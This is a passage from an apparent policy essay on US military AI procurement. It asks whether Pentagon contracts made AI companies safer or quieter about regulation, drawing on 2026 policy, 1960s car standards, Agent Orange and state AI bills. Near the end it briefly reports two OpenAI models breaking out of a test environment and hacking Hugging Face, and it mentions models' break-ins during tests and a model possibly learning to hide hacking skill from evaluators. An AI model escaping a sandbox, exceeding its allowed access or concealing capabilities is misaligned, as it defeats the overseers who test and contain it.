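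In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, proposed a similar clause for civilian purchases. Under the draft, suppliers would give the government an irrevocable license to use their AI for any lawful purpose and could not train their models on government data. The clause would bind companies that sell AI through GSA's main purchasing program, and the agencies that bought the AI would oversee compliance.

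The draft matters to the dependence argument because it would apply to companies with no military customers. To keep its usage limits, a company would have to avoid the Pentagon and at least those federal agencies that buy through GSA. Meanwhile, GSA was still willing to sell a model with limits when a court required it. It restored Claude to its earlier status on April 3, after Judge Lin's injunction, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

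### The June memorandum and the supplier's off switch

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave testing more weight. It requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems to rigorously test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days to submit standard test methods to the White House. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

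Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as a departure from the administration's hands-off approach. The testing provisions support that view and are the best evidence in any of the rules for the procurement argument. However, they make the agencies responsible for testing and require nothing of a supplier until officials write them into contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects officials to do so.

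The same memorandum weakens suppliers by requiring agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This responds to Michael's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It could also affect OpenAI, which says it can update its safety stack at its own discretion. A new classifier that blocked a category of requests might count as a material change or as preventing use.

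Requiring approval for changes to a model helps keep test results valid, since they apply only to the version tested and a supplier that quietly changes the model can make them worthless. But safety staff who discover a dangerous flaw in a deployed model may have to get the customer's approval before they can fix it.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order covers subcontractors, so it could apply to a model used in Palantir's software. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to the White House. The government could drop a supplier that kept insisting on control over its model, without designating the company a supply chain risk.

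Trump's policy offers few limits on surveillance in return. It rules out AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but agencies may lawfully buy much of the personal data that worried Amodei. Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying guidance, which listed prohibited uses.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Gallego feared that the revision would shorten testing and lead to deaths among civilians or friendly troops. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public word of a new version.

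### How a reliability test could give safety staff power

Suppose the Pentagon wants an AI agent that reads fuel and maintenance reports and orders supplies for a military command. The contract requires evidence, at 95% confidence, that the agent places an unauthorized order in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. No published Pentagon rule sets such a threshold, but the procurement argument is about requirements of this kind.

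If the agent's true error rate is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without an error is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors falls below 5% at about 3,000 tasks. The company would therefore need about 3,000 test runs without an unauthorized order to claim with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the agent made one error, the company would need about 4,740 runs in total to support the same claim.

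Someone has to design realistic tasks, define what counts as an unauthorized order, review the runs and sign the result. Safety staff are well suited to this work. If each run takes ten minutes to review, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. The company would have to hire reviewers or move them from other projects.

The Pentagon's 30-day deadline could help the safety team by giving it influence over the civilian product as well as the military one. To deliver a new model within 30 days of its public release, a company would have to start testing before the release. If the model failed, executives would find out while they could still retrain it, and some would hesitate to sell the public a model that had just failed a military test.

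Much of this depends on how the contract defines failure. NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". If the Pentagon requires the agent to carry out every lawful order, a refusal counts as a failure. Safety staff would then spend their time training the model to refuse less, as the "minimal refusal rates" document described.

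A waiver could also make the test irrelevant. If executives expect Michael's board to drop the requirement whenever the requirement would delay a launch, they have little reason to delay one after a failed test. A threshold set by Congress in law would be safer, because the board cannot waive statutes.

Secrecy would also weaken the test. Records of the agent's failures in real use might be classified, in which case most of the company's safety staff could not see them or learn whether the 3,000 test tasks had resembled the real ones. Outside researchers could not check the results.

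The Pentagon may also have too few testers of its own. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent office that tests weapons in realistic conditions. With fewer government testers, officials would have to rely more on evidence from suppliers. They would then be less likely to catch a company that overruled its safety staff and submitted flattering results, even though relying on suppliers' evidence might seem to favor those staff.

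### The agreements with eight suppliers

The Pentagon applied its new priorities in the agreements it announced on May 1, 2026. They cover the use of eight companies' technology on classified networks. The companies include cloud providers and a chipmaker as well as OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Another, Reflection, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the agreements in July.

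The technology will run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security categories for secret and more highly classified data. The Pentagon has disclosed only one term on use, that the companies must allow "lawful operational use". Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's, so it is doubtful that the other seven companies all accepted OpenAI's terms, although The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed they had.

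Warren asked for the full terms and any differences between the companies' terms. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic, and how it compares the accuracy of different models on a particular task. She set a deadline of July 20, but the full terms are still not public.

As evidence of success, the Pentagon announced that more than 1.3 million of its employees had used its AI portal, writing tens of millions of prompts in five months. This fits the January memorandum, in which Hegseth ordered that future funding depend mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". A supplier judged this way has more to gain from making its tool popular than from proving that it rarely fails.

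Reflection's inclusion is hard to reconcile with a strict demand for evidence. Officials may have tested an unreleased model, or may want the company for future work, but they have not explained the choice. Their reasons for signing many suppliers at once are clearer. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor, and Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Having so many suppliers also makes it easier for the Pentagon to pass over a company whose safety staff ask for more time.

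### Red lines in Congress

A law could protect the red lines better than a contract, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. According to Axios, proposals for such a law had made little progress by April 2026, when Google signed its classified agreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that a person with less than five seconds to consider a strike merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice. The group also wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awarded contracts for them.

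Several Democrats introduced bills in the following weeks. The most successful came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed on June 8. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act that included most of its language, with the agreement of the committee's Republican majority. Liang's account of the draft shows that it would require much more evidence than current rules do:

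- Operators must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control.
- The system must give operators enough data to monitor it, and must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

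The draft bill would also turn the directive's review process into law, which would put it outside the authority of Michael's board. Suppliers would probably have to help produce the monitoring data and target records, and their safety staff could learn from the incident database if the Pentagon shared it. But the bill gives the main checking role to the office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

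The draft is weaker than Anthropic's red lines. It prohibits AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it allows other lethal autonomous weapons as long as people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. The draft would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, but Liang found its surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

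The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill in early June, after heated debates about the Iran war and other subjects (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The bill instructs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but lets it make most of the decisions. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months. That is a good reason to keep detailed test procedures out of the law, but a weaker reason for Congress not to decide whether a human must approve a killing.

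Congress had not finished the act by October 6, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent both committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November, *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a separate spending bill, still cited the Senate version of the act by its bill number. If negotiators choose the House's approach, the limits will again depend on the Pentagon's own policy.

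### The White House's unpublished safety framework

The government's strongest demands for safety evidence have come from outside military purchasing. In early May 2026 the White House was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

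On June 2, Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing the most advanced models. The NSA decides which models qualify, and developers may voluntarily give the government access to them up to 30 days before public release. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. The framework and the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models could together give the government about 60 days with a model before the military used it.

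Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but decided not to publish it. The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

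Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test for hacking skill could help a developer train a model to hide that skill. That reason does not explain why the government withheld the unclassified parts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". People in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

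Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that large technology companies in the discussions were also offering ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, while lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The companies apparently saw a link between safety and sales, as the procurement argument predicts, but the framework is not a condition of any known contract.

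Events in June suggest that the government doesn't need to be a customer to get safety work done. According to Forlini, the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. This is a much clearer case of safety work delaying a release than anything in the Pentagon contracts, and the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic.

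In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed further voluntary commitments after meeting Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they promised independent audits and strong internal controls. Audits could strengthen safety staff at all six companies, whatever they sell to the military, but a company that breaks a "morally binding" promise faces no legal penalty.

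The value of this testing depends partly on the testers' independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same administration wants the military to have the newest models within a month of release, so testers who answer to it may find it hard to recommend a delay.

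## Two earlier industries: car makers in the 1960s and herbicide makers in the Vietnam War

The Pentagon's AI purchasing rules are too new to show whether a government buyer can make an industry safer, so this section looks at two cases from the 1960s. The US government required safety features in the cars it bought, and the law soon required them in every new car. This largely fits the procurement argument. Companies that made herbicides for the Vietnam War kept quiet about a poison in their product, but they feared regulation more than the loss of military orders, so their silence supports the dependence argument less than it first seems to.

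### Safety features in government cars

About 48,000 people died on American roads in 1964. Car makers mostly blamed drivers, and no federal law set general safety standards for cars. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, proposed a law setting standards only for the cars the government bought. The House passed his bill in 1959 and 1962, but the Senate did not. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, the car makers' trade association called the bill a needless expense, saying good standards already existed. Congress passed it in 1964, after Roberts agreed to support a Senate chairman's bill on medical care for fishermen.

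Public Law 88-515 barred the government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA) required. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and car makers then had another year and ninety days to comply. The law exempted vehicles for combat, tactical use or military field training.

GSA published 17 standards on June 30, 1965. They covered padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, dual brakes, stronger door latches and steering wheels that absorbed the force of a crash. By October 1966 the list had grown to 26, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1966).

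The car makers strongly influenced the standards. Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry that year, complained that GSA let company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers. He thought the result mostly endorsed devices that the companies already sold as options. This was a fair criticism, but requiring a device extends its protection beyond the people who would pay for it as an option. In 1965 General Motors announced that six optional features, including padded dashboards and sun visors, would become standard on all its 1966 cars. Time's *Autos* attributed the decision to pressure from Congress. *Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, an editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, predicted that GSA's requirements would become the minimum for other cars and "a base for legislative proposals".

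### From a purchasing rule to a general law

The editorial was right. In September 1966 President Johnson signed a law that gave a new safety agency until the end of January 1967 to issue standards for all new cars. Because time was so short, Congress told the agency to base the first standards on existing ones as far as possible, as Carter (1972) later explained on the agency's behalf in *FMVSS Interpretation*. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) lists 22 original standards for passenger cars, 16 of which came at least partly from GSA.

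The steering column is an example of how this worked. In a frontal crash, a rigid column could crush the driver's chest. Research at Cornell had identified energy-absorbing columns as one of the most promising ways to prevent deaths, and the car makers, mainly General Motors, spent more than eight years developing them. GSA then required them in government cars, and the new agency rewrote GSA's standard to cover all new cars. When a test body struck the steering wheel at 15 miles per hour, the force on its chest could not exceed 2,500 pounds. All General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had columns that met the requirement.

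Executives were relieved by the proposed rules because their 1967 models already had most of the features, according to Time's *Autos* (1966). The agency had also dropped a rule on bumper height, although GSA required standard bumper heights on government cars. Ford still complained that it had too little time to comply, and an industry lawsuit forced the agency to replace one standard. Bunch and Kubacki reported that the industry later approved of all but one of the original standards. Their source was a consultant who had recently retired from the car makers' trade association, so this is better evidence that the companies found the standards tolerable than that the standards were strict enough.

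The cars did become safer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, studied accidents in North Carolina and New York and found 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–68 models than in older cars. For 1969 and 1970 models, the reduction was 25 to 30 percent. The general standards took effect only in January 1968, so they can't explain most of the improvement in the 1966–68 models.

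GSA's standards may explain part of it, but so may other pressures. By the 1966 model year, about 30 states required front seat belts. At a hearing in February 1966, the head of the National Safety Council told Senator Abraham Ribicoff that GSA's rules were already changing all cars. Ribicoff disagreed and suggested that the companies had accepted some of the features only because Congress had called them to testify. GSA's effect on the law is much easier to establish than its direct effect on the cars.

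### Why the car standards spread

GSA published its standards, so a new agency could copy them and a critic like Nader could attack them. But much of the Pentagon's AI testing is secret, and legislators cannot easily write a test into law if they have never seen it.

The government also wanted the safety features that the standards required. GSA was buying ordinary cars for federal employees, who had no reason to object to softer dashboards. By contrast, GSA's draft AI clause of 2026 would remove limits that suppliers place on the use of their AI. The 1964 law exempted combat vehicles, so it doesn't show what happens when safety conflicts with fighting.

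Finally, Congress passed a general law within about two years, and without it GSA's influence might have faded. In 1968 Automotive Fleet complained that GSA was still trying to buy cars at a price Congress had set ten years earlier, before anyone required the safety features. Car makers with plenty of other customers did not have to accept that price. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged GSA to "again undertake" standards stricter than the general rules, which implies that GSA had stopped doing so.

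Like the car makers, AI companies sell similar products to the government and the public, so safety improvements could spread the same way. But GSA could specify a force in pounds and test for it, while nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model will deceive its users. A company could satisfy a poor test without making its model safer.

Studies of many firms also suggest that government contracts can change how companies behave. The economist Conrad Miller compared workplaces that came under federal affirmative action rules at different times, as their employers became contractors. Five years after the rules first applied, the Black share of employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying, which Miller attributes partly to better methods of screening applicants. A testing team that an AI company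 built for the Pentagon might likewise outlast the contract, though judging by Miller's figures, such changes are slow.

The management scholar Caroline Flammer tested the reverse, whether socially responsible firms win more federal contracts. To separate cause from correlation, she used state laws that let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders. She found that more responsible firms won more contracts, especially complex ones. This supports the idea that government buyers value a trustworthy supplier when they cannot easily judge the product. Neither study measured whether contractors became quieter about regulation, so neither tests the dependence argument.

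### What the makers of Agent Orange knew

Agent Orange was a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam to strip the leaves from trees. It contained equal parts of two chemicals, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. According to Abboud's *In re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation (1979-1984)*, making 2,4,5-T could also produce dioxin, which scientists later showed to cause cancer. The manufacturers also sold 2,4,5-T for civilian use, so a scandal over dioxin could have cost them far more than their military orders.

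Veterans began suing the companies in 1979, and the lawsuits uncovered internal documents. The Miami Herald reported that the industry had known about dioxin since at least 1964. In 1965 Dow told Monsanto and other makers that they had to solve the problem "before the government found out". Dow changed its manufacturing process and greatly reduced the dioxin in its product. Monsanto and others ignored the warning and kept selling Agent Orange with high levels of dioxin.

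Dow's toxicologist, V. K. Rowe, explained the company's thinking in a letter to a colleague that June. If the contamination harmed consumers, he expected legislation that would ban 2,4,5-T or tightly control it, and he gave this as the main reason for the industry to clean up by itself. Fear of regulation therefore led Dow to make its product safer, but it also gave the company a reason to keep the government uninformed. The makers that did nothing could avoid the cost of cleaner production as long as the contamination stayed secret.

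This is weaker evidence for the dependence argument than it first appears. Rowe worried about rules for a civilian product, and the companies might have been just as secretive if they had never sold to the military. They also had little reason to fear losing their military orders, because the government used the Defense Production Act to make them prioritize those orders. The case does show that a company may hide a danger from a military customer when it expects the news to reach regulators.

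### What the military knew

The herbicide makers' main defense was that the government already knew about the dangers of dioxin. By 1983 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, in *In re "Agent Orange" Product Liability Litigation*, considered it a central issue whether the government knew as much about those dangers as the makers did.

The herbicide makers settled with the veterans for $180 million in 1984, just before trial, so no jury ever decided the case. The next year, Judge Jack Weinstein dismissed a separate suit by a veteran's widow, even though he was willing to assume she might prove that both the government and the companies had known Agent Orange contained dioxin.

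The most damaging statement about the military came from James Clary, a scientist who worked on the Air Force's herbicide program. In 1988 he wrote to a senator that the military had known dioxin could do harm, and that its herbicide contained more dioxin than the civilian version. He said nobody had worried much, because they meant to use the herbicide on the enemy. Clary was one man recalling events two decades later, and what he knew may not have reached the officials who placed the orders.

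How much those officials understood about the danger to people, and when, is still disputed. It was also hard for any veteran to prove that Agent Orange had caused a particular illness. Even if Clary was right, the companies' silence may have mattered, since a clear warning from the makers would have been harder to ignore than scattered knowledge inside the military.

### The government contractor defense

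Later suits by veterans failed because of a rule the Supreme Court announced in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its copilot drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch. His father blamed the design and sued the manufacturer. The Court reasoned that designing military equipment involves choices "between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness", which the government should make without interference from state injury law.

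A supplier can therefore escape liability for a dangerous design under three conditions, which appear in Law Journal Newsletters' *Application of the Government Contractor Defense Affirmed in Agent Orange Cases* (2008):

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

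The Court added the third condition because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers. A supplier might lose the contract by reporting a danger but would lose nothing by keeping quiet. Under the condition, a supplier that hides a danger risks losing its protection from lawsuits.

The rule came more than twenty years too late to influence what Dow told the government in 1965, but the herbicide makers benefited from it. A federal appeals court applied the defense to seven of them in 2001, in an opinion by Judge Reynaldo Garza. Another ended sixteen cases on the same grounds in 2008, in an opinion by Judge Robert Sack. The second court held that a supplier must disclose only risks that would matter to the government's decision. It also reasoned that the government in effect approves a product's design when it keeps reordering the product despite knowing its defects. Companies that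 had wanted to fix a problem before the government found out could therefore still use the defense, even though it is supposed to require candor.

The defense rewards a supplier for reporting the dangers it knows about, but gives it no reason to look for more. A company with a large safety team will discover more dangers and must disclose them to keep its protection, while a company that hardly tests its product has little to disclose. The rule also requires a warning only to the government, so a supplier can comply without telling the public or the soldiers who use the product.

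### Would the defense protect an AI company?

AI companies may struggle to meet the first condition. They design general-purpose models themselves, and the Pentagon then decides whether to use them, which is different from approving drawings for an escape hatch. A contract that required a very low refusal rate would be closer to a precise specification. If the model's failure to refuse then harmed someone, the company could argue that it had built what the government ordered.

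The third condition could help safety staff. A record of briefing the Pentagon on risks might protect an AI company in court, which would give its lawyers a reason to want frank briefings. But the warnings could remain secret, so they would do little for the public debate over safety law.

A company that supplies a model under compulsion may have less protection than it expects. After the Agent Orange settlement, two of the makers asked the government to reimburse them, partly because it had ordered them to produce the herbicide. The Justice Department answered that the Defense Production Act protects suppliers only from claims by customers whose orders were delayed or displaced by government orders, and does not require the government to cover other losses. The Supreme Court ruled against the companies in 1996. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the same law against Anthropic,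 the company would have had no assurance that the government would cover its losses if people were hurt.

AI companies have so far been more open than the herbicide makers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were open about their models' break-ins during tests. But a model may fail only in conditions that its developer never tested, whereas Dow could measure the dioxin in its product before shipping it.

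## What the companies asked of AI safety law from 2024 to 2026

AI companies argue about regulation openly, in letters to governors, testimony and company statements, so readers can compare what each one asked for before and after it took on military work. The makers of Agent Orange, by contrast, discussed regulation in private letters that became public only after veterans sued.

If the dependence argument is right, companies that supported safety regulation should have asked for less of it once they had Pentagon contracts. Anthropic should have gone back to asking for more after the Pentagon cut it off in early 2026. Meta, which earns almost nothing from the military, should have changed its position least.

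| Date | Company | Position | Military work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Meta | Opposed California's SB 1047 | Llama's license still prohibited military use |
| Summer 2024 | Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Share of a Pentagon cloud contract; weapons pledge in force |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 | Military ban dropped; no Pentagon contract yet |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Thought SB 1047 probably did more good than harm | Exceptions for some intelligence analysis |
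| August 2024 | xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047 | No Pentagon agreement yet |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead of its own rules | $200 million agreement since June |
| From August 2025 | Meta | Funded committees against strict state AI laws | Army headsets with Anduril |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed California's SB 53 | $200 million agreement since July |
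| April 2026 | OpenAI | Backed a limit on liability in Illinois | On classified networks since February |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Opposed that limit | Excluded by the Pentagon |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Supported Illinois's SB 315 | As in April |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Asked Congress for mandatory tests and a power to block models | Excluded |
| 2026 | Google | Disagreed with Anthropic over a Massachusetts bill | Classified agreement in April |
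| August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Asked for stricter rules in California and mandatory ones from Congress | On classified networks |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Draft federal bill leaked | Excluded |

### SB 1047, before the Pentagon contracts

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their most expensive models for the ability to help cause mass deaths or severe cyberattacks, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Large technology companies disdained it more than any other AI bill in the state that year, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

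Meta objected in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Meta also argued that developers would stop publishing their models if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them. Google warned that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI.

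OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated August 21, arguing that AI-enabled biological or nuclear weapons were a national security matter for federal bodies, including "the various defense and intelligence agencies". OpenAI could have taken this position without trying to please those agencies, which would soon be its direct customers. Companies that operate nationally often prefer one federal regulator to fifty state ones, and in 2024 Congress had passed no AI safety law for OpenAI to comply with.

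On the same day, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". The company had already persuaded legislators to weaken the bill by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowing the state's power to act before a model did any harm. It still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred. Its letter was the most favorable from the four companies, but it did not fully endorse the bill.

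Some people inside the companies went further and backed California's AI bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they included xAI's head of legal affairs and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* noted that Musk supported the bill too.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They did so well before the Pentagon agreements of 2025, so those agreements cannot be the reason. The hope of a contract could still have influenced OpenAI, which had dropped its ban on military work in January 2024, but it is a poor explanation for Meta's opposition, because Meta still banned military use at the time.

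### Opposite positions eight weeks after the same award

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators softened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The changes included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

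To avoid a separate California system, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025, to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center evaluate its models. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) compared state AI rules to regulations that might have held back California's aerospace companies during the Space Race.

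If Newsom had agreed, OpenAI's relationship with the federal government would have helped exempt it from state law. Close ties to the government can therefore weaken regulation without silencing anyone, because they give a company something to offer in place of regulation. However, OpenAI's agreement was with a civilian testing center, and the company had argued for federal control a year earlier, before it had a Pentagon contract.

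Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8. It too would have preferred a federal law, but it wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

OpenAI and Anthropic each took a position on the state's rules exactly eight weeks after the Pentagon announced that company's award. The two awards had the same ceiling and almost identical terms, so the contract alone can't explain why OpenAI tried to get around the rules while Anthropic asked for them.

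Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is the hardest case for the dependence argument, although Anthropic gave up little by making it. The company already published a safety plan of the kind the bill requires, and the Pentagon had not yet threatened any AI supplier. Still, Anthropic endorsed the bill while the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei had already argued against a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the New York Times in June 2025, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic its agreement a month later.

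New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. The legislature passed it with a requirement for independent audits, but negotiators removed the requirement after months of heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI now counts both laws among those it has supported, but it lobbied against SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A company that has "supported" a law may therefore have accepted it only late or in a weakened form.

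### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

In April 2026, two months after it entered classified networks, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers from liability even if their models helped cause 100 or more deaths. To qualify, a developer needed only to publish a safety plan and avoid causing the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Munis reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) that Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, called this approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

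Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and held them liable for certain harms to children.

But OpenAI was also becoming more open to state regulation. That same month, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by passing similar laws, which might become a national standard in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic then supported SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits. TechNet, an industry association, had objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national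 standards. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

OpenAI went further in August by asking California to toughen SB 53. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, as well as stronger security. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets up a system for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks. It has since become law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

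Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some of these bills because its models had suddenly become much more capable. The Hugging Face break-in probably added to the pressure, but OpenAI had supported SB 315 before it happened. OpenAI may also have stood to gain commercially. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller competitors would struggle to afford the staff and monitoring. Kimura added that the rules might be necessary anyway.

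Whatever its motives, OpenAI asked for more regulation as its military work grew. The dependence argument predicts the opposite. OpenAI attributed the change to its models' capabilities and did not mention demands from military customers, so the change is not evidence for the procurement argument either.

### Should federal law override state laws?

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Congress could replace many different state rules with one strong national standard, or remove them and put little in their place.

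In 2025, some Republicans in Congress and the White House wanted to suspend state AI laws. Lehane wrote at the time that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress. Forlini took this as a strong hint that the company favored the suspension (*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, 2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a more balanced proposal. Their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to hire independent organizations to audit them twice a year. The auditors would have had to report any imminent catastrophic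 risk to law enforcement, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

Safety advocates liked the audits far more than the freeze. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who criticized Google's Pentagon agreement, judged the proposal the best federal safety framework anyone had put forward. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he concluded that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the minimum set by the states into a "federal ceiling".

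Six days after the draft appeared, Anthropic published its own framework. According to Quartz (2026), the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay those that posed catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should override state rules only on the specific matters a strong federal law covered, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

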